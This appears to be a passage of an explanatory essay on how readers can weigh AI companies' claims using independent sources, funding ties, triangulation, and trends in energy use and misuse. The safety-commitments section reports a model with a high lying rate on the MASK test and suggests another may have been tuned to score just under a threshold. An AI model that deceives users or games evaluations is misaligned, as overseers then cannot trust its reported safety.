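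Meta disclosed less after that. It described the data for Llama 3, released in 2024, as more than 15 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources". Court documents unsealed in January 2025 showed that Meta had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library, to train its models, and that an internal memo included a proposal not to disclose this. The public description was arguably true, since anyone can download from LibGen, but most readers would have pictured ordinary websites. The memo suggests that Meta left LibGen out on purpose.

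Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, listed its training data as public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and data the company generated. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and trained models on sets of books chosen from the combined library. Readers couldn't have learned this from the card. Alsup ruled that the training was lawful but that building a library from pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling doesn't establish which books were used to train which commercial models, so it doesn't prove that anything on the card was false.

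In both cases the gap came from vague wording. Newer summaries are also vague, even though California now requires them. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A summary this general would be very hard to contradict with a court record. xAI has challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing.

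### Safety commitments and later conduct

Safety frameworks are promises about future conduct rather than reports, but companies publish them as descriptions of how they operate, and outsiders can sometimes compare them with what the companies did. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a record of apparent violations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes four of the group's cases along with the companies' replies. She is a critic of the companies, so her account represents one side.

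xAI's case has the clearest numbers. Its framework of August 2025 said that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Unless the framework contained such an exception, this looks like a plain breach. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, which might be luck or might mean that xAI had trained it to get just under the line.

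The dispute about Google is over which model it had tested. Google promises to run new safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and that further evaluations had confirmed it was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which would mean the public got the right safety report a week late. If Google did run the further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise in substance, but nobody outside the company can check whether it ran them then.

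OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its framework required. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity risk, which critics say should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only to models that can also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it says it cannot robustly measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded the wording was clear. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

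In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet certain safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic announced the change, so it didn't make a false statement, but anyone who had used the old policy to predict the company's behaviour would have been wrong.

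Companies do keep some commitments, which a record of violations leaves out. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the level at which its policy required them. Customers could see the filters blocking requests. This is still a mixed case, because the filters were missing on the contractor platforms.

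### Why these cases give no general error rate

People had reasons for choosing which claims to check, so the share that failed in these cases may not match the share of all company claims that are false.

Suppose companies publish 1,000 claims and 50 of them, or 5%, are seriously wrong. Critics check 60 claims they find suspicious, and 30 turn out to be wrong, or 50%. A testing group checks 200 claims that are easy to check. The companies knew these claims might be checked and were careful with them, so only two are wrong, or 1%. Both groups did honest work, but neither rate is close to 5% because neither group checked a representative sample.

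The claims that get checked are not a representative sample, and they can make company reports look either less or more accurate than they are. The EPA calls factories to verify their toxic release reports, but it concentrates on those with the largest releases or the largest changes from the previous year. This helps it find important mistakes, but the results are a poor guide to how common mistakes are. The SEC pursues companies it already suspects, and in Nate's case reporters had written about the manual work years before the charges. Copyright plaintiffs ask about copyrighted books, so their lawsuits reveal little about other training data, such as private messages. Checks of GPQA scores, by contrast, can make company reports look more accurate, because the test is easy to rerun and every company knows that outsiders will rerun it.

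Most benchmark scores have no second report to compare them with. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. That party was sometimes an outside tester rather than the company. Where more than one party had reported a score, 7.2% of the combinations showed a gap above the paper's 5% threshold. Among the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure, 94 (52%) exceeded the threshold. The disagreement rate therefore depends on which cases are counted. The threshold also ignores chance variation, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

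Companies were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out tasks on its own, but for only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. Agentic results are among the least likely to have a second tester, though they need one most because they depend heavily on the harness, the software used to run the model.

Epoch's table is a fair starting point for judging a released model's reported score on a standard test, because Epoch didn't pick the models for looking suspicious. But its reassuring results don't extend to claims about how many internal sessions a company monitors. To estimate an error rate for those claims, someone would have to sample them at random, as the Food and Drug Administration once did with nutrition labels, and check them against the company's records.

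## Testing whether outside research is independent of the company

Nobody checks a random sample of AI companies' claims, so readers usually have to look for outside corroboration. A newspaper that copies a figure from a press release doesn't corroborate it, because the newspaper would have printed the figure even if it were false.

### Adding up two sources

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a company's monitor reads at least 90% of internal sessions. The company says it does, and its statement has a likelihood ratio of 3, so Bayes' rule raises the reader's belief to 75%. Then a former employee who saw the logs says the same, also with a ratio of 3. If the two sources are independent, their ratios multiply, the odds become 9 to 1, and the reader's belief rises to 90%. If the former employee never saw the logs and is only repeating the company's blog post, the reader's belief should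 stay at 75%.

Many real cases fall between these two. The general rule is:

odds after both = odds before × ratio of the first source × ratio of the second, given the first

The last term is the probability that the second source agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the probability that it agrees when the first is wrong. Suppose a reporter repeats the company's claim 80% of the time when it is true but 40% of the time when it is false, because she sometimes phones an engineer who knows the truth. Her ratio is 2, which doubles the odds to 6 to 1 and raises belief in the claim to about 86%.

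Two sources are independent in the sense needed here if, once the truth is held fixed, a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two good thermometers can meet this condition and still nearly always agree, because both respond to the temperature, and their agreement is still useful. Two laboratories that have never heard of each other can fail the condition if they both use the same faulty test.

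### Goldman's guru

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how someone who knows little about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. He objects to simply counting the experts on each side, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence for what he believes. The same is true of people who pass on a rumour.

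His proof uses the rule above. A follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's ratio is 1. Someone who repeats only 40% of the guru's true claims and 40% of the false ones also has a ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The second person can investigate without relying on the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or they can listen to the first person's reasons, try to refute them and fail. The second way is important for AI companies because much outside work starts from the companies' own documents. A reviewer who checks a risk report for errors can add evidence without collecting any data, but only about the kinds of error a reader could spot in the report.

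Counting repeats of one estimate as separate sources can make a reader far too confident in it. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 53 gave the same estimate, either as about 3 watt-hours per request or as ten times the energy of a Google search. A reader who started at even odds and treated those 53 articles as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, would end up more than 99% confident in the estimate.

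Goldman accepts that numbers can matter, but thinks a small group of experts who reached their views separately can outweigh a larger group who didn't. A reply, *When experts disagree* (2006), argues that his principle isn't true in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Following someone can also be evidence, because people choose whom to follow. If a hundred competent engineers each compared the available testers and chose to rely on the same one, their choices would be some evidence that the tester is good. A newspaper that covers a company because it is famous isn't choosing it for its reliability, so the coverage isn't evidence of this kind.

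### When one source beats two

Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that two independent sources are not always better than one source consulted twice. In their model, a source is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable source is always right. An unreliable source answers at random, saying "yes" with probability *a* whatever the truth. The table gives a reader's belief after two "yes" answers, starting from even odds.

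| | Both answers from one source | Answers from two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 20%, *a* = 20% | 88% | 84% |
| *r* = 20%, *a* = 90% | 57% | 62% |

In the top row, an unreliable source seldom says "yes", so hearing it twice from the same source is a good sign that the source is reliable. That gain outweighs the benefit of independence. In the bottom row, an unreliable source says "yes" nearly all the time, so repetition reveals little about it. For this kind of test, two independent sources do better when:

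(1 − r) × (1 − a) < 1/2

One source can therefore be the better choice only if *r* and *a* are both below one half. Company publicity is unlikely to meet that condition, because a company that publishes unreliable statements about its own safety will usually make them favourable. That puts *a* close to 1, so a reader should prefer a second source.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. If they are biased and always give the same answer, a second "yes" from the same source adds nothing. In the top row, belief would then be only 69% after two answers from one source, compared with 84% after one answer from each of two sources. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allowed reliable sources to make occasional mistakes and biased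 ones to be less consistent. They still found cases where two answers from one source give stronger support than answers from two sources, but over a considerably smaller range.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that more good news from one source can lower a reader's confidence. Suppose a company runs very hard tests of its monitor, which a good monitor passes half the time and a bad one passes 5% of the time. The company is equally likely to be honest or dishonest in reporting its results, and if it is dishonest, it announces a pass 95% of the time, whatever the result. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the monitor is good should be 59% confident after one announced pass, but only 56% confident after a pass in a second, different test. Even with a good monitor, an honest company would report two passes only a quarter of the time, so the second pass mostly makes the reader suspect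 the company of dishonesty.

This result holds despite Claveau's objection. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that independent sources did better than a single source in all their direct comparisons, but that testing more aspects of a claim doesn't always help. They call the preference for varied evidence an "exception-prone rule of thumb". For claims about AI companies, looking for a new source is usually a better use of time than collecting more statements from the same one.

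### Tracing a number to its origin

To find out whether an outside source is independent, a reader can follow its key number back to where somebody first measured it, and ask five questions:

- Who first measured it, and how?
- Who held the data?
- Who paid for the work?
- Who could veto publication, or see the results first?
- Did the authors know the company's own figure before they finished?

The answers to the first two questions reveal copying and shared errors in the data. Payment and vetoes affect which results become public. The last question matters because people tend to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones.

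When a news article repeats a company's figure, the company is still the source. For example, OpenAI ran the test that gave o3 a 25% score on FrontierMath, so an article repeating that score is good evidence that OpenAI reported it but adds no evidence that it was right. If the reporter also quotes somebody who tested the model, that person is a separate source, and the reader should trace their number too.

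Before the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff began a set of experiments on how Facebook and Instagram affect political attitudes. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta says it didn't pay the outside researchers and that they had full independence. Several of the researchers and an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, said Meta supplied virtually all the data the researchers asked for and didn't try to influence the work, the journalism magazine CJR reports. But Meta employees were coauthors, and the experiments ran on Meta's systems.

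In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Wagner discussed his conclusion that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but had "independence by permission". That seems right. The academics could catch a mistake in the analysis, so their agreement with Meta's staff is some evidence that the analysis was sound, but they were much less able to catch a mistake in how Meta recorded what its users saw. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) also warns about projects where company scientists may get a "first look" at the results, because the company could quietly change or abandon a project whose findings it disliked, and outsiders would see only the projects it let continue.

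Epoch AI ran its own test of the released o3 model and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI evidently didn't block this, even though it had paid for the benchmark. But Epoch knew that OpenAI had reported 25%. A tester who knows the company got 25% will probably search for bugs after getting 10%, but may not after getting 24%. This biases outside results towards the company's, so agreement deserves slightly less weight than it seems to, and a disagreement that remains after that search deserves more.

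A company can also influence a test in smaller ways. For example, Z.ai supplied the prompt for CAISI's mathematics tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers also decide who gets access to unreleased models and in what form.

**A court exhibit.** The memo that proposed not disclosing Meta's use of the pirate library LibGen came from inside Meta, so in one sense it isn't an outside source. But it wasn't written for the public, and Meta couldn't keep it secret once the court unsealed it, so it is largely free of the bias that affects publicity. It still shares any mistakes that Meta's staff made about their own work. If a memo and a press release agree that a safeguard exists, the company probably isn't lying, but it could still be wrong. Lawyers also pick exhibits to help their side, so one memo may not represent what most staff thought.

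### What funding shows

A large body of medical research compares company-funded studies with other studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference, and industry studies were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so a reader of a sponsored study should look at the results before the summary.

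Readers can't work out from the 1.27 alone how much to discount a sponsored success, because the discount depends on whether sponsorship raises the success rate for drugs that work, drugs that don't, or both. Suppose half of drugs work, and independent studies report success for 60% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. The overall success rate is then 40%, and the likelihood ratio is 3, meaning a reported success is three times as likely if the drug works. Sponsorship raises the overall rate to about 51%. If it raises both rates in proportion, to 76% and 25%, the ratio is still 3, and a sponsored success is as informative as an independent one. This could happen if companies ran larger trials that detected real effects more often but were also less rigorous in some ways. If the whole increase comes from drugs that don't work, their rate rises to about 42% and the ratio falls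 to 1.4. After a sponsored success, a reader who started at even odds should put the probability that the drug works at 75% in the first case and 59% in the second.

The link also varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of funding in surgery, of which five found a significant link and six didn't. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients. However, 32 of the 40 industry trials (80%) had positive conclusions, against seven of the 11 with other funding (64%). The ratio of about 1.26 is close to Cochrane's, but 11 trials are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

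For AI, the evidence is mostly about how common financial ties are. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those whose funding could be determined, 52% had received grants or awards from large technology companies. When past jobs, internships and funding during graduate study were also counted, 84% had some tie. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 97% did.

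These percentages leave out everyone whose history wasn't on their website. Hiscott repeats two of the study's figures, 88% for AI faculty and 97% for ethics, without mentioning this. The 88% is 75 of 85 people, but the study covered 135 AI faculty, and the histories of the other 50 were unknown. The true share could be from 56%, if none of those 50 had ties, to 93%, if all did. For ethics, the range is 65% to 98%. Most of these professors probably had some tie, but a summer internship ten years ago is a weak reason to distrust someone's research, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they don't mean to question anyone's integrity.

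Funding may influence which questions researchers ask more than how they answer them. In 1986, the tobacco industry's research council boasted that it had given independent scientists more than $130 million, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Litigation later revealed that the people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, had rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Even if every paper was honest, the collection as a whole misled people.

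*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder pattern that might have a similar cause. Of 295 papers on social media in leading journals, 49% had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% showed any tie in the paper itself. Even among papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Papers with ties were more common in research on how users share misinformation and rarer in research on platform dynamics. The study can't show that money caused this difference in topics, since companies may fund people who already work on topics they like. It is still worth searching for an author's ties elsewhere, because a declaration of "no competing interests" is poor evidence that there are none.

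Some AI evaluators now publish who funds them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that the nonprofit got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations without conditions. Transluce got nothing from the companies and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. The policy also bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

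Losing nearly a third of its income would hurt Transluce, so it has some reason not to upset Anthropic's staff. But the donors don't control what it publishes, and some may donate because they want their employer to face tougher scrutiny. The funding is a reason to check whether Transluce treats Anthropic more gently than other developers, but it isn't evidence that any particular result is wrong. If an evaluator criticises its donors' employer, the funding makes the criticism more credible.

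An evaluator with no financial ties to a company could still share its blind spots. People who test AI models often come from the same universities as the people who build them, and may have similar ideas about which dangers are worth testing for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Goldman thought outsiders would find this kind of bias hardest to detect, because consulting another expert doesn't help if everybody in the field shares it.

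### Choosing methods with opposite errors

Perfect independence is rare, so it helps to choose sources whose likely errors differ. Epidemiologists call this triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out minimum criteria for it. Researchers should compare at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated. The approaches must address the same question and allow for differences in timing. Researchers should also state each approach's main biases and, where they can, which way those biases push the result, ideally including some that push in opposite directions.

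One of their examples is a study of what causes bowel cancer. If researchers compare patients with healthy people, the patients may over-report habits they have heard are risky, which makes those habits look more dangerous than they are. If researchers instead compare bowel cancer patients with patients who have other cancers, a habit that causes several kinds of cancer will look safer than it is. If both comparisons point to the same habit, neither error can explain the agreement.

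Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't count as triangulation, according to Lawlor and colleagues, because any mistakes in the data will affect them all. Different results also don't always mean that one method is wrong. In another of their examples, clinical trials, long-term observational studies and genetic studies all found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but the size of the effect varied. Known biases should have exaggerated the effect in the first two, yet it was largest in the genetic studies. The likely explanation is that the approaches covered different lengths of time. The trials followed people for about five years on average and the observational studies for 13, while genes affect blood pressure over a lifetime.

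In an invented example, an AI company's logs suggest that its monitor reads 95% of internal sessions. This is probably too high, because sessions that bypassed the system were never logged. A survey of former employees suggests 80%, which is probably too low, because people who noticed a gap are more likely to reply. The true figure is therefore probably between 80% and 95%, and neither error can explain why both methods show that the company monitors most sessions. A second count of the same logs with better software might also give 95%, but it would miss the same sessions.

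All of this depends on correctly judging the direction of each error. Former employees, for example, might overestimate coverage if they assumed the company was watching everything. Researchers should write down which way they expect each method to err before they see the results, because afterwards it is easy to think of a convincing reason for either direction.

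## Matching outside research to a trend in company reports

Companies often publish trends, such as rising misuse of their models or falling energy use per prompt. A trend can be accurate even when every figure behind it is wrong. A bathroom scale that reads 10% too low will still correctly show a 5% weight gain since last year, as long as the scale hasn't changed.

### Why a trend can be sounder than a level

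A company's count of misuse depends on how much misuse happens and on coverage, the share of real cases that the company detects and reports:

reported cases = true cases × coverage

Suppose a company reports 100 cases one year and 200 the next. If it caught 20% of cases both times, the true numbers were 500 and 1,000. Both reports were far too low, but the doubling was real. Dividing the second year by the first shows why:

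growth in reports = growth in true cases × growth in coverage

Each "growth" in the formula is the later figure divided by the earlier one. If coverage stays the same, its growth is 1 and doesn't affect the result.

Now suppose the company built better detectors, and coverage rose from 20% to 40%. With 500 cases of misuse each year, it would have caught 100 in the first year and 200 in the second. The number caught would have doubled because of the detectors, even though misuse didn't grow.

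A reader who doesn't know the coverage can still calculate how much it would have to change to explain the trend by itself. Here it would have to double. Coverage could double from 20%, but not from 60%, because it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 60%, the true number of cases must have grown by at least 20%, from about 167 to at least 200.

Some constant errors don't cancel out when years are compared. If each year's report included 60 innocent users whom the company flagged by mistake, the real cases it caught would have risen from 40 to 140, or 3.5 times as many, while the published total only doubled from 100 to 200.

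Reporting methods change often enough to make some trends misleading. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed 11,079 incidents in 2024 and 4,875 in 2025. *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026* (Hamlaoui, 2026) attributes the drop to a change of method, but anyone who read the totals as a trend would conclude that attacks in Europe had more than halved. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to keep the same methods, boundaries and categories from year to year. A company that improves its detectors could also run the new ones on last year's logs, or stage the same fake attacks every year and publish the share it catches.

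### Four tests of fit

An outside study can check a company's trend only if it measures nearly the same thing. Besides asking whether the study is independent, a reader can apply four tests:

- Does it measure the same quantity? A median differs from an average, and a share of cases can rise while the number of cases falls.
- Does it cover a comparable population? Teenagers on a hacking forum and a state intelligence service may use the same model very differently.
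- Does it cover the same period and generation of models? A productivity study from early 2025, for example, reveals little about tools released in late 2026.
- Does it draw the same boundary around what it counts? One study may count only the electricity that a chip uses, while another adds the cooling.

A study that fails a test can still be useful if the reader knows roughly how large the mismatch is and can correct for it.

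### Energy per prompt

In August 2025 Google published an unusually detailed figure for how much electricity one prompt uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory of their host computers for 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for busy periods for 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads for 0.02 Wh. The figure leaves out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own device.

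The energy figure depends heavily on what is counted. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

"Median" also has an unusual meaning in this paper. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models rather than individual prompts, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They preferred a median because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest. A median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts won't give Google's total. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 Wh and 10% used 5 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the average about 0.72 Wh, three times as high.

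According to the paper, the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. If Google drew the same boundary in both years, a proportional error in the boundary should cancel out of the comparison. But the median can change sharply when prompts move from one model to another. In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 8 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.24 Wh. If the large model's share of prompts falls from 55% to 45%, the median falls 33-fold while the average falls by only 17%.

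Some switching of this kind may well have happened, because Google lists smaller models trained by larger ones among the reasons for its savings. The 33-fold fall also implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than double a well-known 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT. Google's starting point may therefore have been unusually high, though the comparison is only a hint because the models are different.

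Outsiders can't meter Gemini's energy use. Direct measurement is impossible for models that people reach only through a company's servers, as *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) explains, so researchers estimate energy use with formulas. The formulas can work fairly well when researchers know the model's size. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), a formula gave a result 23% above the metered value for a model with 24 billion parameters. For Gemini, researchers would also have to guess the model's size and how Google runs it.

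People often cite several other figures alongside Google's. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh but didn't explain what that figure covered. Microsoft researchers estimated a median of 0.31 Wh in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). They also listed the ML.ENERGY benchmark's measurements of downloadable models, including 0.21 Wh for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20.9 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

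Two newer studies measured energy use with meters. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested downloadable models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) tested small models on consumer hardware.

| Figure | Quantity | Population | Period | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues: 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt | Gemini app | May 2025 | Chips, host computers, idle machines, overheads |
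| Altman: 0.34 Wh | "Average" query | ChatGPT | June 2025 | Not stated |
| Microsoft: 0.31 Wh | Median query, estimated | Typical chatbot use | 2025 | Similar to Google's |
| ML.ENERGY: 0.21 Wh | Median query, measured | Llama 3.1 405B | 2025 | Chips only |
| *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*: 1.5 to 50 Wh | One correct answer | Open-weight models that scored above 80% | 2026 | Chips only |
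| *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*: 1 Wh | One prompt | A 4-billion-parameter model in reasoning mode | 2026 | One graphics chip |

The estimates in the first three rows all put a typical chatbot prompt in 2025 at a few tenths of a watt-hour, which supports the rough size of Google's figure. Microsoft's paper lists Google's figure, so its agreement counts for slightly less. These sources aren't precise enough to separate 0.24 Wh from, say, 0.4 Wh. They also can't be used to check the 33-fold fall, because none of them includes a matching figure for May 2024.

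The 2026 figures are higher largely because the models were doing longer tasks. Similarly, the Microsoft study found that long reasoning answers used about 3.91 Wh, 13 times its median. Coding agents also multiply the number of queries. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison posted an estimate that one heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, or about one dishwasher run. Google doesn't appear to have updated its number, which reflects chatbot use in May 2025 and is a poor guide to the energy agents use today.

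Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a university that estimates its AI electricity use by multiplying one "typical" energy figure by the number of prompts its staff and students type. The estimate misses about 70% of the electricity at today's level of use and 93% in a heavy-use scenario for 2030. This is because the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the energy, and because one visible prompt can set off many further unseen calls to the model.

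This doesn't contradict Google, which never claimed that its median could be used to calculate a total. Garland and Heneghan's model also relies on assumptions. They call their mix of tasks illustrative and take several settings, including the allowance for spare machines and uneven demand, from the Microsoft study. For a university with 20,000 students, they estimate 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1. The finding that typical figures understate the total is much more reliable than the exact percentage.

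### Misuse in threat reports

Misuse is harder to check than energy use because no meter exists for it, and each company counts only the attackers it catches among its own users. The clearest published trend comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

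Coverage can also distort a share if it changes more for one group than for another. The sample had about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and almost 1.3 in the second. If the attackers hadn't changed, a riskier account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level.

That would be a big change, but it's possible. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and better investigations might add detail mainly about serious cases. More detail could also raise an account's score even if the attacker did nothing different. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise.

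Their other evidence for a real change is weaker than the headline figure. Searching for accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and similar tools became 12% less common. These shifts point towards riskier activity, but they are small. The median attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and the most popular techniques barely changed. The risk probably did rise, but the increase from 33.5% to 56.1% shouldn't be taken as a measurement of how much.

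Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), is less suitable for measuring a trend. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warned that they weren't typical. The report describes AI's role in cyberattacks as moving "from assistant to orchestrator", and AI carried out or coordinated most of the attacks it covers. In the 832-account sample, only 6.5% of attackers used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The two sets of cases overlap by only about four months, so the difference between them reflects both selection and dates.

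OpenAI's reports have similar limits. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), but this is a running total, so it can only go up. Detection also depends partly on luck and on other companies. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and without it the case might never have been counted.

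Attackers also switch between companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. If 100 of them switched from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's count could rise and OpenAI's could fall while total misuse stayed the same. Adding the two counts wouldn't fully solve this, because the sum would include anyone who used both models twice and miss anyone who ran a downloaded model at home.

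### What outsiders can confirm about misuse

Security firms see attacks from the victim's side, so they can catch cases that AI companies miss, but they often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, or which model. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. News Times (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89%. These figures may measure different things, because the second could include attacks that those adversaries carried out without AI.

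CrowdStrike's trend broadly fits Anthropic's, but both could be wrong for the same reason. A firm can call a group "AI-enabled" only after noticing that it uses AI, and the whole industry has been looking harder for signs of AI. CrowdStrike also sells protection against the attacks it counts.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), by Google's security firm Mandiant, is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Mandiant found attackers using AI to work faster, especially in early stages such as researching targets and writing malware, but didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Anthropic's 832 accounts showed the same concentration on early stages. This is useful support because Mandiant started from break-ins and Anthropic from conversations with Claude. However, Mandiant's data covers only part of the period in which Anthropic saw the riskier accounts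 increase.

**A shared source.** Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is only partly an outside check on Anthropic's reports. It covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and uses data from police forces, law firms, insurers and others. But according to TechTarget, Verizon's researchers worked with Anthropic on the section about how attackers use AI, so where that section agrees with Anthropic, it is mostly repeating Anthropic's data. Its finding that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques is still informative, because a company advertising its models' power might prefer the threat to seem more novel.

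Other publications then misreported a Verizon figure. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, whether or not the attackers used AI. The headlines of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* and *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, both present 31% as the share of breaches in which AI helped. A reader could easily take these as two confirmations that AI plays a part in nearly a third of breaches. The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) is also easy to misread, because "linked" could cover anything from a ransom note written with a chatbot to an attack run by an agent.

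Davison (2026) writes in *AI crosses from assistant to operator in cyberattacks* that Check Point, another security firm, reported in July 2026 that AI had moved from assisting attackers to carrying out attacks. This is nearly the same as Anthropic's claim. Before counting it as corroboration, a reader should check whether Check Point relied on the same incidents, such as the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

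Outsiders can sometimes confirm a single case more easily than a trend. In its September report, Anthropic describes suspected Russian spies who redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malware, and notes that Microsoft had reported on the same method in July. Microsoft's report supports the claim that the attacks happened, but it would support Anthropic's account of Claude's role only if Microsoft had separate evidence of it.

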